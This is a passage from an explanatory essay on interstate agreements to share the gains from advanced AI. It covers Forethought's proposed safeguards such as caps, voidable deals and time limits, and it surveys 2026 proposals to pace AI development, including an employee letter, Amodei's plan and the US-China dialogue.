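People who sign early may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought compares them to children, who are not allowed to sign long-term employment contracts or take on debt. Someone who later becomes wiser might not only regret losing the gamble but also see that the reasoning behind the deal was bad from the start. For instance, they might have signed without imagining what they could do with so much wealth.

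A president could also sign an agreement that binds citizens who are not yet born, on the advice of AI systems that the president does not fully understand. But refusing to sign can be just as permanent, because if one state then wins everything, the loser will have no chance to act on any wiser views it later reaches.

Forethought discusses several safeguards, mostly for private deals. The simplest is a cap, such as a rule that nobody may commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Two cautious states that each promised the other 10% would still get about three-fifths of the benefit of an equal split while risking a fifth as much.

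Another safeguard is to void deals that were unwise given what the parties could have known when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and Forethought would allow broader grounds. The parties might agree to let a future AI model judge whether they had reasoned badly. Someone would still have to distinguish a real mistake from a winner's regret, because the winner would have a strong incentive to claim it had made a mistake and there is no court between states to reject that claim.

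A time limit also reduces the harm a mistake can do. Two states might share only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiate again near the end of that period. But as with a short contract between firms, whichever side is ahead by then can refuse the old terms. Both states can foresee this, so they have a reason to spend the last years of the deal strengthening their positions.

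Expecting an agreement to collapse can make it collapse sooner. Suppose cooperation is worth 20 units a year to each state, and a state that secretly starts racing gains 100 units in the next negotiation but loses whatever cooperation remains. Cheating is worthwhile once fewer than five years are left. If both states expect the deal to collapse in year 15, cheating is therefore worthwhile in year 11. They should then expect a collapse in year 10, and repeating this reasoning moves the expected collapse to the first day. Real governments may not think so far ahead, and they could avoid a fixed end date by letting either side leave with ten years' notice. The same countdown would then start only if one of them gave notice.

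### Moves to slow down in 2026

The main proposals of 2026 would limit the pace of AI or prepare to do so, but none would divide AI's gains between states. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at its release, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later gained more. The signatories want the option of slowing down but do not call for an immediate slowdown.

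Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, and democracies would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He expects this to gain time without the United States losing its lead. In November, he added an outline for American legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but he still rejects a pause.

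The US and Chinese governments have moved more cautiously. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May to hold talks on AI, and in July AsiaOne reported that the talks were planned for September (*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

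AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

| Proposal or agreement | Limits the pace of AI | Shares gains between states |
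|---|---|---|
| Power-sharing deal (Forethought) | Only if needed to keep the balance | Yes |
| Technology sharing (Stafford and Trager) | The laggard gives up some research | Yes, through shared discoveries |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Yes | No, apart from possible benefits for joining |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Asks for the tools to do so | No |
| Pacing plan (Amodei) | Yes | No |
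| US–China dialogue | No | No |

IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the US-China AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Verification would make any later deal easier to enforce, including one to share gains. But the talks may also reveal who is ahead. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials say they value the talks partly for what Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses. If Washington learns that the American lead is secure, it will have less reason to share gains by the time the two countries can verify a deal.
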